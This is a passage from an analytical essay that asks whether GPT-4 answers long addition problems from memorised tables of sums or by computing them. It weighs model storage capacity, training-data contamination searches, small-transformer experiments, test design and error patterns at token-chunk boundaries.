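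This does not make a five-digit table likely. The table would need 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, about ten times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. GPT-4 also had much else to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other random people, and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, it stored one-twentieth as much of the useful material. When they showed it each fact 1,000 times, most of the loss disappeared.

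Storage becomes too small at about six digits. The answers to all six-digit sums would take up 2.6 times the available storage, or 1.3 times if a + b and b + a share an entry. The training text is a tighter limit. It could have contained each six-digit sum only about twice, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to store even 1 bit per parameter.

From seven digits on, the model's storage and its training text are both too small for the table. The answers to all seven-digit sums need 300 times the model's storage. Even a training text made up entirely of seven-digit sums would contain only about one in 75 of them, so if GPT-4 remembered all of that text, it would get about 1.3% of random seven-digit sums right. GPT-4 got most of Singh and Strouse's random sums right, and those had operands of seven digits or more.

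The number of sums exceeds the number of atoms in the universe only at around 40 digits. People who make the counting argument often make this comparison, but they don't need it, because the table stops fitting in the model more than thirty digits earlier.

### If the reported figures are wrong

Each extra digit multiplies the number of sums by a hundred, so a tenfold error in the parameter count or the token count moves the limit by about half a digit. With 18 trillion parameters, GPT-4 could store the six-digit table, but the seven-digit table would be 30 times too large. With 180 billion, it could still store the five-digit table in about a fifth of its storage, but the six-digit table would be 26 times too large. A training text of 130 trillion tokens could hold at most 13% of the seven-digit sums, while one of 1.3 trillion could still hold every five-digit sum 18 times. To store all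 ten-digit sums, GPT-4 would have to be about 400 million times its reported size.

The constant of 3.6 bits per parameter could also be too low for a model this large. But even if each parameter were a 16-bit number and every bit were used to store sums, the model would hold 2.9 × 10¹³ bits, and the seven-digit table would still be 68 times too large.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates GPT-4's size without relying on leaks. Li asked models 1,400 obscure factual questions, such as when a little-known university was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. A model has to store such facts because it cannot work them out, so a larger model should answer more of the questions correctly. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 0.6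 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 0.2 to 2 trillion. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is near the top of that range.

Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the first version of the study in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the small models' scores and so inflated the estimates for the large ones. They also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or paired with a wrong answer. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They do not trust the new estimate either. They think such a large change is a sign that the method is unreliable, though they consider the idea behind it sound. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, and the estimate for GPT-5.5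 is now 4.7 trillion.

This estimate varies too much to settle how large GPT-4 is, but the argument about sums holds despite the uncertainty. At the bottom of Li's range, 0.2 trillion parameters would hold 7.2 × 10¹¹ bits, enough for the five-digit table but much too little for the six-digit one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, also estimates 0.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o, based on its price and speed, with a possible error of a factor of two. If he is right, a table of whole sums is an even worse explanation of GPT-4o's answers than of GPT-4's.

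### Would a model with room for a table use one?

GPT-4 has room both to store short sums and to learn the rule for addition, so correct answers to short sums can't show whether it memorised them. In a very small experiment, *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) found that larger models were worse at finding the rule.

Four networks were trained on every addition and subtraction of two single digits except the four that combine 5 and 7. All four networks learned the training set perfectly. The smallest, with 1,460 parameters, also got the four missing sums right on all ten attempts at each. The other three, with about 5,300, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters, got them wrong every time. The largest still failed after 1.5 million training steps, 50 times the usual number. On a second task, reciting 50 capital cities, the smallest network scored 8.2% and the others scored 100%.

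Barron and White conclude that a small model has to find the structure in its data because it cannot store the data, while a larger model memorises it. The experiment gives this idea limited support. Only four sums were missing, and the smallest network had not learned to add in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding the single-digit ones, it got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right.

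The network with 1,460 parameters may have generalised for some reason other than lack of storage. The 196 answers in its training set amount to about 830 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 2,900 bits, if that rate holds for such a small network. The larger networks had very few training examples. A small network in *Arithmetic with Language Models* did generalise, on binary numbers of up to seven bits, which form 16,384 different sums.

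The pattern also cannot extend to GPT-4 on long sums. When Barron and White trained their networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, which is closer to how a language model learns, none of the four got any of the sums left out of training right. If GPT-4 behaved the same way, it would fail nearly every random seven-digit sum. The experiment does show that a network can get every sum it was trained on right and still get the sums in between wrong. That is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 can add because it answers 5 + 7 correctly.

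### The objection that a table of sums is easy to compress

All the measured capacities come from random data, which can't be compressed. The answers to all seven-digit sums take up 2 × 10¹⁵ bits when written out, but a program of a few lines can print them. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their bound cannot apply to one fixed dataset, because a designer could build that dataset into the network's structure and need no trained parameters. Their counting argument works only for facts that could have been different, so it doesn't apply to sums.

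The objection is right that the third column of the table gives the storage needed if the answers are treated as unrelated, and that a model that uses the relationships between them needs far less. GPT-4 may therefore contain a compressed table of answers.

The usual reply is that compressing the table amounts to finding the rule for addition. Consider all the ten-digit sums whose first operand is 4837926150. If they are arranged in a row by second operand, each answer is one more than the last, so the model needs to store only the first answer, 5837926150, where the second operand is 1000000000. There are 9 billion such rows, and storing their first answers at 34 bits each takes 3 × 10¹¹ bits, about 5% of GPT-4's storage, so a table covering every ten-digit sum fits easily. But to find 4837926150 + 3519748264, the model has to start at 5837926150 and move 2,519,748,264 places along the row,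 which means adding those two numbers. The compressed table saves storage by requiring the model to do an addition each time it looks up an answer.

Morris and colleagues build a similar idea into their definition of memorisation. They count as memorised only the information about a particular example that a good general model of the data would not supply. Their example is 2¹⁰⁰. The answer has 31 digits, but a model that can do the calculation doesn't need to store any of them. They also note that a model can add two numbers without having seen the equation before. For the same reason, Li left out questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on years.

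But a compressed table need not contain the right rule. A table for adding three-digit chunks is about 10¹⁴ times smaller than the table of ten-digit sums, but with a faulty carry procedure it still gets some sums wrong. A collection of heuristics also compresses the table, but loses more information. The reply shows that GPT-4 must use some regularity in addition, but not which regularity or whether it holds for every sum.

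Compression also doesn't remove the limit set by the training text. However compactly a model stores what it has read, it has to get the answers to unseen sums some other way. Even if GPT-4 had read 13 trillion tokens of nothing but ten-digit sums, about 93 million sums would be missing for every one it had read.

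## Checking whether enough of the sums were in the training data

GPT-4's training text must have contained far fewer sums than its size would allow, since most of it was presumably not arithmetic. Outsiders cannot count them, but researchers have searched for sums in the training text of other models, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-3, released in 2020.

### Searching for the test sums

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a test on 2,000 random additions of two numbers below 1,000. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of them right. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, OpenAI searched the training text for each sum in two forms, as in "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456", and found 17 of the 2,000. GPT-3 got 94.2% of 2,000 subtractions right, although a similar search found only 2 of them. It did better on the operation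 with fewer matches, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were recalling answers.

Because the test numbers were random, we can estimate from the result that about 8,500 of the million possible pairs occurred in one of the two forms.

The search could have missed many occurrences of the sum. It would not match "123+456=579" without spaces, "the sum of 123 and 456", or an invoice that lists 123 and 456 above a total of 579. It would also miss the reversed sum, 456 + 123, and the subtraction 579 − 456 = 123, which contains the same fact. But some of the 17 matches may have been useless to the model, because "123 plus 456" can occur in a text that never gives the answer.

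If GPT-3 relied only on recall, about 80% of the sums must have been in its training data, which is 94 times the share OpenAI's search found. Allowing for sums with the two numbers swapped roughly halves this factor. Other formats would still have to contain about 47 sums for each one in the two forms OpenAI looked for. That seems unlikely, but the search does not rule it out, because the numbers are small and the internet has so many tables.

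Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, made a similar check on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. Dalton searched the post-training data, the selected questions and answers used to train a model after it has learned from general text. This data contained 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, 1 of 98 four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. Dalton points out that the longer sums could still have appeared in the earlier training data. But a steep fall is to be expected, since there are 10,000 times as many possible four-digit sums as two-digit ones.

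A few long sums with striking patterns do occur often. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with 99999999, but then gave the same answer to 12345678 + 8765432, whose correct answer is 21111110. The paper suggests that GPT-3 had memorised the first sum from the internet, which is probably right for this pair. But this tells us little about random eight-digit sums, which hardly anyone has ever written down.

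### How much a table would have to cover

A simple formula connects a model's accuracy to the number of sums it must have memorised. Suppose a table contains a share c of all sums of some length, and the model always answers those correctly. On the remaining sums it succeeds at a rate g, by guessing or by some kind of calculation. Its accuracy on random sums is then

a = c + (1 − c)g, which gives c = (a − g)/(1 − g).

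If the model sometimes gets a stored sum wrong, the table has to be larger, so the formula gives the smallest possible share.

Suppose GPT-4 gets 60% of random ten-digit sums right, a lower rate than Singh and Strouse measured on sums of seven to nine digits. If it can only guess when a sum is not in the table, g is practically zero and the table has to contain 60% of all ten-digit sums. If it has some other method that works part of the time, the table can be smaller:

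| Success on unseen sums (g) | Smallest share of sums in the table (c) | Number of sums in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30% | 43% | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 59% | 2.4% | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |

At its reported size, the training text could hold at most 8.7 × 10¹¹ ten-digit sums. The lookup table would need about two million times that many even in the last row, where it accounts for only one percentage point of the accuracy.

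Solving the formula for g, the success rate on unseen sums, gives g = (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy on all sums and c is the table's share. If the training text contained only ten-digit sums, c would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and g would be 59.9999996%. GPT-4's accuracy on ten-digit sums outside its training data is therefore practically the same as its accuracy on all ten-digit sums.

For GPT-3's three-digit additions, c is 0.85% and g is 80.0% if the search found every sum that the text contained. If it missed nine out of ten, g only drops to 78.4%. The formula is less useful for two-digit sums. Olmo 3's post-training data contained 78% of Dalton's two-digit sums, so a model trained on it could score 78% on them by recall alone. When a table contains every sum, accuracy depends only on the table, so it can't be used to estimate g.

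### Why models do better on common numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that searching for whole sums, as OpenAI did, is not enough. They found that accuracy also depends on how often the individual numbers occur in the training text.

Razeghi and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its training data was the Pile, a published 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile, then tested GPT-J on 5,000 additions with a first operand below 100 and a second operand from 1 to 50. They subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of first operands from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

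With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right, and its accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher with common operands than with rare ones. For multiplication, its accuracy was 35.9% and the gap was 77.6 points. The researchers also counted how often two numbers occur within five words of each other. The gap for addition was 21.7 points when they ranked the problems by how often both operands occur together, and 21.9 points when they ranked them by how often the first operand and the answer occur together.

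These gaps show that GPT-J did not have a procedure that works equally well for all small numbers. They don't show that it was recalling sums, because a model that computes could produce them in several ways:

- It may read rare numbers less well. A model learns what a token stands for from the text in which the token occurs, so it may know less about 83 than about 20. If it adds correctly but starts from a poor representation of 83, the answer will be wrong.
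- Common numbers may be easier to add. They tend to be small or round, and 20 + 30 involves no carry.
- It may compute most sums and remember a few. A model that computes with 80% success and has also memorised the most common sums would show a gap of up to 20 points.

We would expect the larger gap for pairs of numbers if the model were recalling answers. But common numbers also appear together more often, so the pair counts partly measure the same thing as the single counts. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated other explanations.

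The gap can depend heavily on the prompt. In another of their tasks, GPT-J had to convert decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. With two solved examples, accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. With eight, accuracy was 99.6% and the gap had disappeared. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the gap with two examples can't have been because GPT-J was unable to convert the rarer numbers.

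The study also covers only 5,000 small sums, few enough for a model to memorise them all. Even its "rare" numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times. A comparable test for ten-digit operands would check whether GPT-4 does better on sums whose three-digit chunks are common. If it does, that would be consistent with both a memorised table of chunk sums and a general algorithm that sometimes misreads its input.

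### Sums that programs generate

Training text can also contain computer-generated sums. One of the Pile's 22 sources is a set of school mathematics questions that DeepMind generated with a program, and a program can easily produce a billion sums. OpenAI may have added similar material to GPT-4's training text, so a sceptic can object that no test shows anything until OpenAI publishes the data.

OpenAI could have used programs to add every three-digit sum to the training data many times over without anyone outside the company noticing. It could not have done this for ten-digit sums, because there are too many to fit in the training text, whether people or programs write them.

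GPT-4 is also more likely to have learned some kind of procedure if its training data included generated sums. In experiments with open models, training on generated problems improves results on problems that were not in the training data. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) mixed additions of numbers from 0 to 999 into ordinary web text, so that they made up 7% of the tokens. In the typical run, the model got 90% of held-out sums right after 201 million tokens. By then it had read roughly 1.5 million sums, probably including most of those that were not held out. A memorised table could not have supplied the held-out answers, but the experiment does not show that a few examples are enough.

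*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used a much smaller share, replacing 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, with generated mathematics problems and worked solutions. None of the test problems' solutions appeared in the training problems. The training solutions had at most ten steps, but the model also solved some problems that needed eleven. Its accuracy fell quickly as the problems became more complex.

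A more direct check, which only OpenAI could run on GPT-4, is to delete the test sums from the training data and train the model again. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) did this for two small models whose scores on school word problems had improved after training on a generated arithmetic set. It removed every example with a calculation that also occurred in the test problems, except single-digit calculations. The results hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from memorising those particular calculations.

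The training data also has to cover the way a test presents the sums. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, every addition in training came after about 500 tokens of text. Accuracy was low and erratic when a sum came at the very start of the input, even for models that were almost perfect on sums in the usual position. MIT CSAIL found something similar in a version of GPT-3, which added numbers in the familiar format but, with only solved examples to guide it, failed on the same sums when they had a separator between the digits. A model's failure in an unusual format is therefore weak evidence that it memorised its correct answers in the usual one.

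### How few examples are enough to learn addition

If a model can learn to add from a small sample of sums, it doesn't need training data that covers most of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained networks of 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. Each digit was a separate token. When the networks wrote their answers in the normal order, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85%, even with 10,000 training sums. When they wrote the units digit first, they went from failing to almost perfect somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training sums, which is less than half a percent of the million possible pairs.

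Lee and colleagues compare this sudden improvement to matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table when only some of its entries are visible. In a table of sums, three entries at the corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. For example, 47 + 12 = 59, 30 + 85 = 115 and 30 + 12 = 42 together give 47 + 85 = 59 + 115 − 42 = 132. The table is a matrix of rank 2, and an algorithm can usually complete such a matrix from a number of entries roughly proportional to the number of rows, which is far fewer than the total. For the 10,000 sums of numbers with up to two digits, both a standard completion algorithm and the network began to succeed at about 1,500 examples.

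But the network cannot simply have been completing a table. A completion algorithm can't fill in a row that has no visible entries, so it can't add a number it has never seen in a sum. Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the numbers below 1,000 from the training data, and the network that wrote the units digit first still got every tested sum with those numbers right. It had seen all their digits in other numbers. When the researchers instead removed the digit 5 from the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%.

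A table of ten-digit sums has 9 billion rows, and a completion algorithm would need at least one training example from each. A model that works with digits or chunks can apply what it has learned from one number to another, so it doesn't need a sum from every row.

Models that cannot split numbers into digits seem to need a larger share of the table. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer network on modular addition with the numbers from 0 to 58, where the answer starts again from 0 after 58. Each number was a single token, and the network had to train on about a quarter of the 3,481 possible pairs before it could answer the rest. GPT-4's chunks are also single tokens, and a quarter of all pairs of three-digit chunks would be 250,000. That estimate is probably too high for GPT-4, because in matrix completion the necessary share gets smaller as the table grows.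 Modular addition also differs from GPT-4's task because it has no carries from one chunk to the next.

With a scratchpad, a model can learn to add from a handful of sums of each length. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Arithmetic*, trained an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to add one column at a time and write down the carry and its position after every step. They generated 20 random sums for each combination of operand lengths, and somewhat more for short operands. The model got 98.6% of 100-digit sums right. Twenty examples cover practically none of the 8.1 × 10¹⁹⁹ pairs of 100-digit numbers, but they contain 2,000 columns, enough for each of the 200 single-digit facts to appear about ten times.

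The same model did much worse when Lai and colleagues trained it to give only the answer, getting 64.8% of ten-digit sums right and none of the 50-digit ones. So the result with 20 examples doesn't show that GPT-4 could learn direct addition from as few. The step-by-step version also made mistakes on numbers with repeated patterns, such as 999… or 456456…, by adding or leaving out a repetition. The researchers suggest that training on more examples with such patterns might help.

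Leaving a digit out of the training data does more damage than leaving out individual sums. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 additions and subtractions of two to four single digits, but left out every problem that contained zero or had zero as the answer. The symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10. None of the networks learned to handle zero in the test problems, even those first trained on ordinary English text. With 64 examples of zero in the training set, the network first trained on English got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. When Zeng and colleagues left out other digits instead, the networks did best without the middle digits and worst without 9, possibly because a network can infer a missing 5 from the digits on either side.

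The range of the training examples matters as well as their number. Lee and colleagues' networks failed on numbers longer than those in their training data. Barron and White's smallest network had the same trouble beyond single digits, and they call what it learned "narrow extrapolation".

For GPT-4's ten-digit sums, a table of three-digit chunks with carries has two million entries. A random ten-digit sum uses two of them in its middle chunks, so every entry would appear after about 15 million random sums. At 15 tokens per sum, those sums would make up about 0.002% of the reported training text. If the model needed only a quarter of the entries, as in *Assign and Add*, about 300,000 sums would be enough. The training text could therefore have contained every short sum and every piece of the long ones, but nearly all of the long sums that GPT-4 gets right must have been missing from it.

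## Testing GPT-4 on long sums and reading its errors

A long random sum is almost certainly new to GPT-4, so its score on such sums measures how well it adds without a stored answer. A capability test, which looks at a model's answers but not its internal workings, is therefore a reasonable place to start. The wrong answers are often more informative than the right ones, because different methods produce different errors.

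### Designing a fair test

A fair test of direct addition goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a length and have a program draw both operands at random from all the numbers of that length. Draw new ones for every test, so that no earlier publication can have put them into the training text.
2. Send each sum in a new conversation, through an interface that gives the model no way to run code.
3. Decide in advance whether the model may use a scratchpad. If it may not, ask for the answer alone, switch off any built-in reasoning and count replies that show working separately.
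4. Repeat this at several lengths, with enough sums at each.
5. Publish the model version, the prompt, the settings, the scoring rule and every reply.

The scoring rule can change the result. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study of how models fail at addition, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) removed all commas from each reply and accepted it if any string of digits in it was the right sum. If the sum is 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counts as correct. This generous rule means that the low scores in their study are not due to formatting.

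The number of sums a tester needs depends on how rare the errors are. If a model gets a fraction p of sums wrong, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a model that gets 100 out of 100 right could still have an error rate of about 3%. By the same 5% threshold, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right could have an error rate of about 14%. A piece table that looks only one chunk ahead for a carry fails on about one random ten-digit sum in a thousand, so a tester would need about 3,000 sums, all of them right, to make that method unlikely.

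These calculations cover only sampling error. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) measured how much a score also depends on how the task is presented. They gave GPT-4 several simple tasks, usually with 500 random trials for each version. In one, GPT-4 counted how often "mango" occurred in a list of 15 words, each of them "mango" or "peach". It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. Sampling error would explain a difference of only a few points. With lists of 20 words, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered the score from 48.2% to 29.6%. GPT-4 also got 80% of products right when it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, but 69% when the two-digit number came first.

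Ball and colleagues use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for testing one wording and one kind of input and then drawing a conclusion about the task in general. They did not test addition, but GPT-4's addition scores also vary with wording and input. *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* reports much better results for "sum of 2, 3, 4" than for "2 + 3 + 4". *LLMs can dream of electric sheep, but can they add?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo does much better when the first number is at least as long as the second, perhaps because people usually write the longer number first. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. This doesn't show that GPT-4 lacks a general algorithm, since it may have a good one but read the question unreliably.

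No test of this kind can prove that a model follows the rule for every length. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, connect this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Those answers therefore can't show which of the two operations the person was using.

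Mohsenvand (2026) proves a related result in *Sketchpad* for networks that can read their own earlier steps, as a language model does when it uses a scratchpad. For any finite set of test sums, there is such a network that gets them all right but fails on a longer sum. A random test can still give an upper bound on the error rate at the lengths it covers, and most of the dispute about GPT-4 is over ordinary lengths, such as ten digits.

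### GPT-4's scores on random sums

The lowest published score on ten-digit sums is in Motohiro's (2023) *The Issues of Large Language Models indicated by Addition Experiments on GPT4*, a report for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. GPT-4 got every three-digit sum right but only 60% of the ten-digit ones, and prompts that encouraged it to add step by step did not help.

| Test | Model and conditions | Right |
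|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums (Motohiro) | GPT-4, 2023 | 100% |
| Ten-digit sums (Motohiro) | GPT-4, 2023 | 60% |
| 90 sums, operands of 7–9 digits (Singh and Strouse) | GPT-4, March 2023 version, eight solved examples | 84.4% |
| The same 90 sums with commas (Singh and Strouse) | As above | 98.9% |
| About 20 sums of two large numbers (*Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*) | GPT-4, asked for a number only | 70% |
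| 400 sums from the same range (*Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*) | As above, temperature zero | 93.5% |
| 400 sums from the same range (*Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*) | As above, with a more forceful prompt | 97.5% |
| 600 sums, operands of 1–5 digits (*LLMs can dream of electric sheep, but can they add?*) | GPT-4 Turbo, early 2024 | 100% |

Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable, which seems right for arithmetic. The first batch in *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* was so small that its true rate could have been between about 46% and 88%, but even the top of that range is below 93.5%. The numbers in these sums were larger than 812,400, the upper limit in the essay's earlier test. In most of the wrong answers in the 400-sum test, the thousands digit was one too low, as it would be if the model lost the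 carry from the last three digits.

The mix of sums may explain most of the gap between Motohiro's 60% and Singh and Strouse's 84.4%, which was on only slightly shorter numbers. Singh and Strouse found that, without commas, GPT-4 mainly had trouble with sums whose answer has more digits than either operand, so that the chunks of the answer do not line up with those of the operands. About 60% of random sums of two ten-digit numbers have an eleven-digit answer. Singh and Strouse used seven-, eight- and nine-digit operands in all nine combinations, and when the operands differ in length, the answer is rarely longer than both. Only about 21 of their 90 sums should have had a longer answer. If GPT-4 got a third of such sums right and all of the others, it would score about 85% on a test like theirs and 60% on one like Motohiro's.

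This is a reconstruction from two rough figures, and the two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4. But it fits both scores and suggests that GPT-4 struggled at ten digits less because of the numbers' size than because of how their digits were split into chunks. Motohiro suggests instead that language models cannot extract what different cases of addition have in common, which seems too strong. A model that had extracted nothing in common from the sums it had read would get almost no ten-digit sums right, but GPT-4 got 60%.

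GPT-4o, whose tokeniser also groups digits in threes, was one of the seven set-ups that Bie and colleagues tested. The others were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code. They used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." and drew 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per set-up. In every set-up without code, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The error counts in the paper imply that at least a quarter of all 70,000 answers were wrong. Bie and colleagues also tried several other prompts, but none did much better.

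Gemini 2.5 Pro with code did best because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made mistakes when it did not use the program or miscopied its result.

### How newer models do

Models released since then do much better, at least when they can reason before they answer. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand gave ten language models 20 random sums at each of five lengths. In most cases, the limit was 32,768 tokens for working and answer combined. The table gives the number of right answers out of 20 for five of the models.

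| Digits per operand | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 300 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The three models on the left made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits. Running out of tokens caused most of the failures of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b, and 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their seven wrong answers looked like their right ones and differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

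All of this is evidence about addition with a scratchpad. It doesn't show how well these models add when they answer directly.

Mohsenvand's own system shows that much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of which digits to add. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, got none of the ten-digit sums right by itself. Mohsenvand then trained it on the 242 different columns that can occur in an addition, once blanks and incoming carries are included. An ordinary program showed the model one column at a time and wrote down its output. This combination got all 20 sums right at every length, including 1,000 digits. Each step depends only on the current column, so checking the 242 columns is enough to guarantee that the model does its part of every sum correctly. GPT-4 has no such program and has to find the matching digits itself.

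### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of GPT-4's right answers lead to different expectations about its wrong ones:

| Explanation | When it should fail | What the wrong answer should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sum table | On nearly every long sum, because the sum is not stored | The answer to some other stored sum, or an unrelated number |
| Piece table with faulty joining | When a carry passes between pieces, or when pieces do not line up | Most pieces right, with an error where two pieces meet |
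| Heuristics | Where rules are sparse or conflict | About the right size, with wrong digits that no rule fixes firmly |
| General algorithm with occasional slips | At any step, and so more often on longer sums | Right except for the consequences of one slip |

A perfectly executed general algorithm would make no mistakes, so GPT-4's errors leave the last row as the only version of the general-algorithm explanation that is still possible. That row overlaps heavily with the second row because a slip in carrying and a faulty rule for carrying can produce the same wrong digit.

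### Errors where chunks meet

Singh and Strouse examined errors most closely in GPT-3.5, which uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4 and makes more mistakes. They generated 1,300 new sums, 100 for each combination of operand and answer lengths between seven and nine digits. On sums written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 right when the answer was as long as the longer operand, but only 33 of 400 when the answer was longer than both operands.

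In nearly all of the failures in the second group, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, sometimes along with a few of the next digits. The fourth digit is hard because of how the numbers are split into chunks. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first pair of chunks (830 and 352) totals 1182. The second pair (208 and 945) totals 1153, so it leaves 153 and carries 1, which raises the first total to 1183. The digits of the answer are therefore 1183, 153 and 6, but the model has to write them as 118, 315 and 36. To produce 315, it needs the last digit of 1183 and the first two digits of 153.

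GPT-3.5's probabilities for the second chunk were spread about as widely as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, even when its answer was right. Singh and Strouse suggest that it was guessing a chunk with the right last two digits and a random first digit. Such a guess would succeed about 10% of the time, close to 8.25%.

The remaining mistakes were much less severe. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed 25 of the 1,300 sums, and without them it missed 56 of the 900 in which the answer was no longer than the longer operand. Of these 81 mistakes, 77 were off by one, and in 75 of those the wrong digit was the last digit of a chunk, where a carry from the next chunk arrives. In the off-by-one mistakes, the correct chunk always ranked second in the model's predictions.

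The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy. This would be surprising if GPT-4 added digit by digit and sometimes lost a carry, because more carries would mean more chances to fail. It is less surprising if GPT-4 adds whole chunks, because a carry inside a chunk takes no extra step. For example, it could recall the sum of 208 and 945 as a single fact, without carrying from the units to the tens.

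If the errors came from failed recall, the wrong chunks should tend to be ones that are common in text. Singh and Strouse had no access to the training data, so they used the order in which tokens were added to the tokeniser as a rough guide to their frequency. Without commas, 56% of GPT-3.5's wrong chunks were more common than the right ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the off-by-one errors, they compared the right chunk with its two neighbours and found that the model had picked the most common of the three about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Frequency therefore has at most a small effect on these errors.

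When the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. So it could regroup the digits and then add them, but it did not do both within the forward passes that produced a direct answer. Adding spaces, which gave the model extra tokens without changing how the digits were grouped, did not help.

Singh and Strouse report a milder form of the same weakness in GPT-4. Longer answers were again the main cause of the lower scores without commas. The gap between scores with and without commas was smaller in the June 2023 version than in the March one, and it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the awkward grouping and that GPT-4 Turbo is probably smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI has not confirmed its relative size.

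### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Bie and colleagues looked for two kinds of mistake in much longer sums. The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. They counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one operand up to ten places in either direction. They excluded answers that just repeated an operand.

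In the sum 4837926150 + 3519748264, for example, moving the first number three places to the left gives 4837926150000 + 3519748264 = 4841445898264. A model whose answer began 484144 would have made a misalignment error. There are only 20 possible shifts and about a million possible sets of first six digits, so a random wrong answer would match one of the shifted sums about once in 50,000 times.

The second kind is a close-carry error. Bie and colleagues compared the answer with the correct sum from left to right and stopped at the first wrong digit. If that digit was one too small and the column to its right totalled exactly 10, including any carry from further right, the model had missed a carry that was only just needed. If the digit was one too large and the column to its right totalled exactly 9, the model had added a carry where the total fell just short of needing one. For example,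 any answer in the twenties for 11 + 19 = 30 is a close-carry error, as is any answer in the thirties for 10 + 19 = 29.

Together, the two tests account for most of the mistakes of every model:

| Model | Digits per token | Share of mistakes that are misaligned or close-carry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
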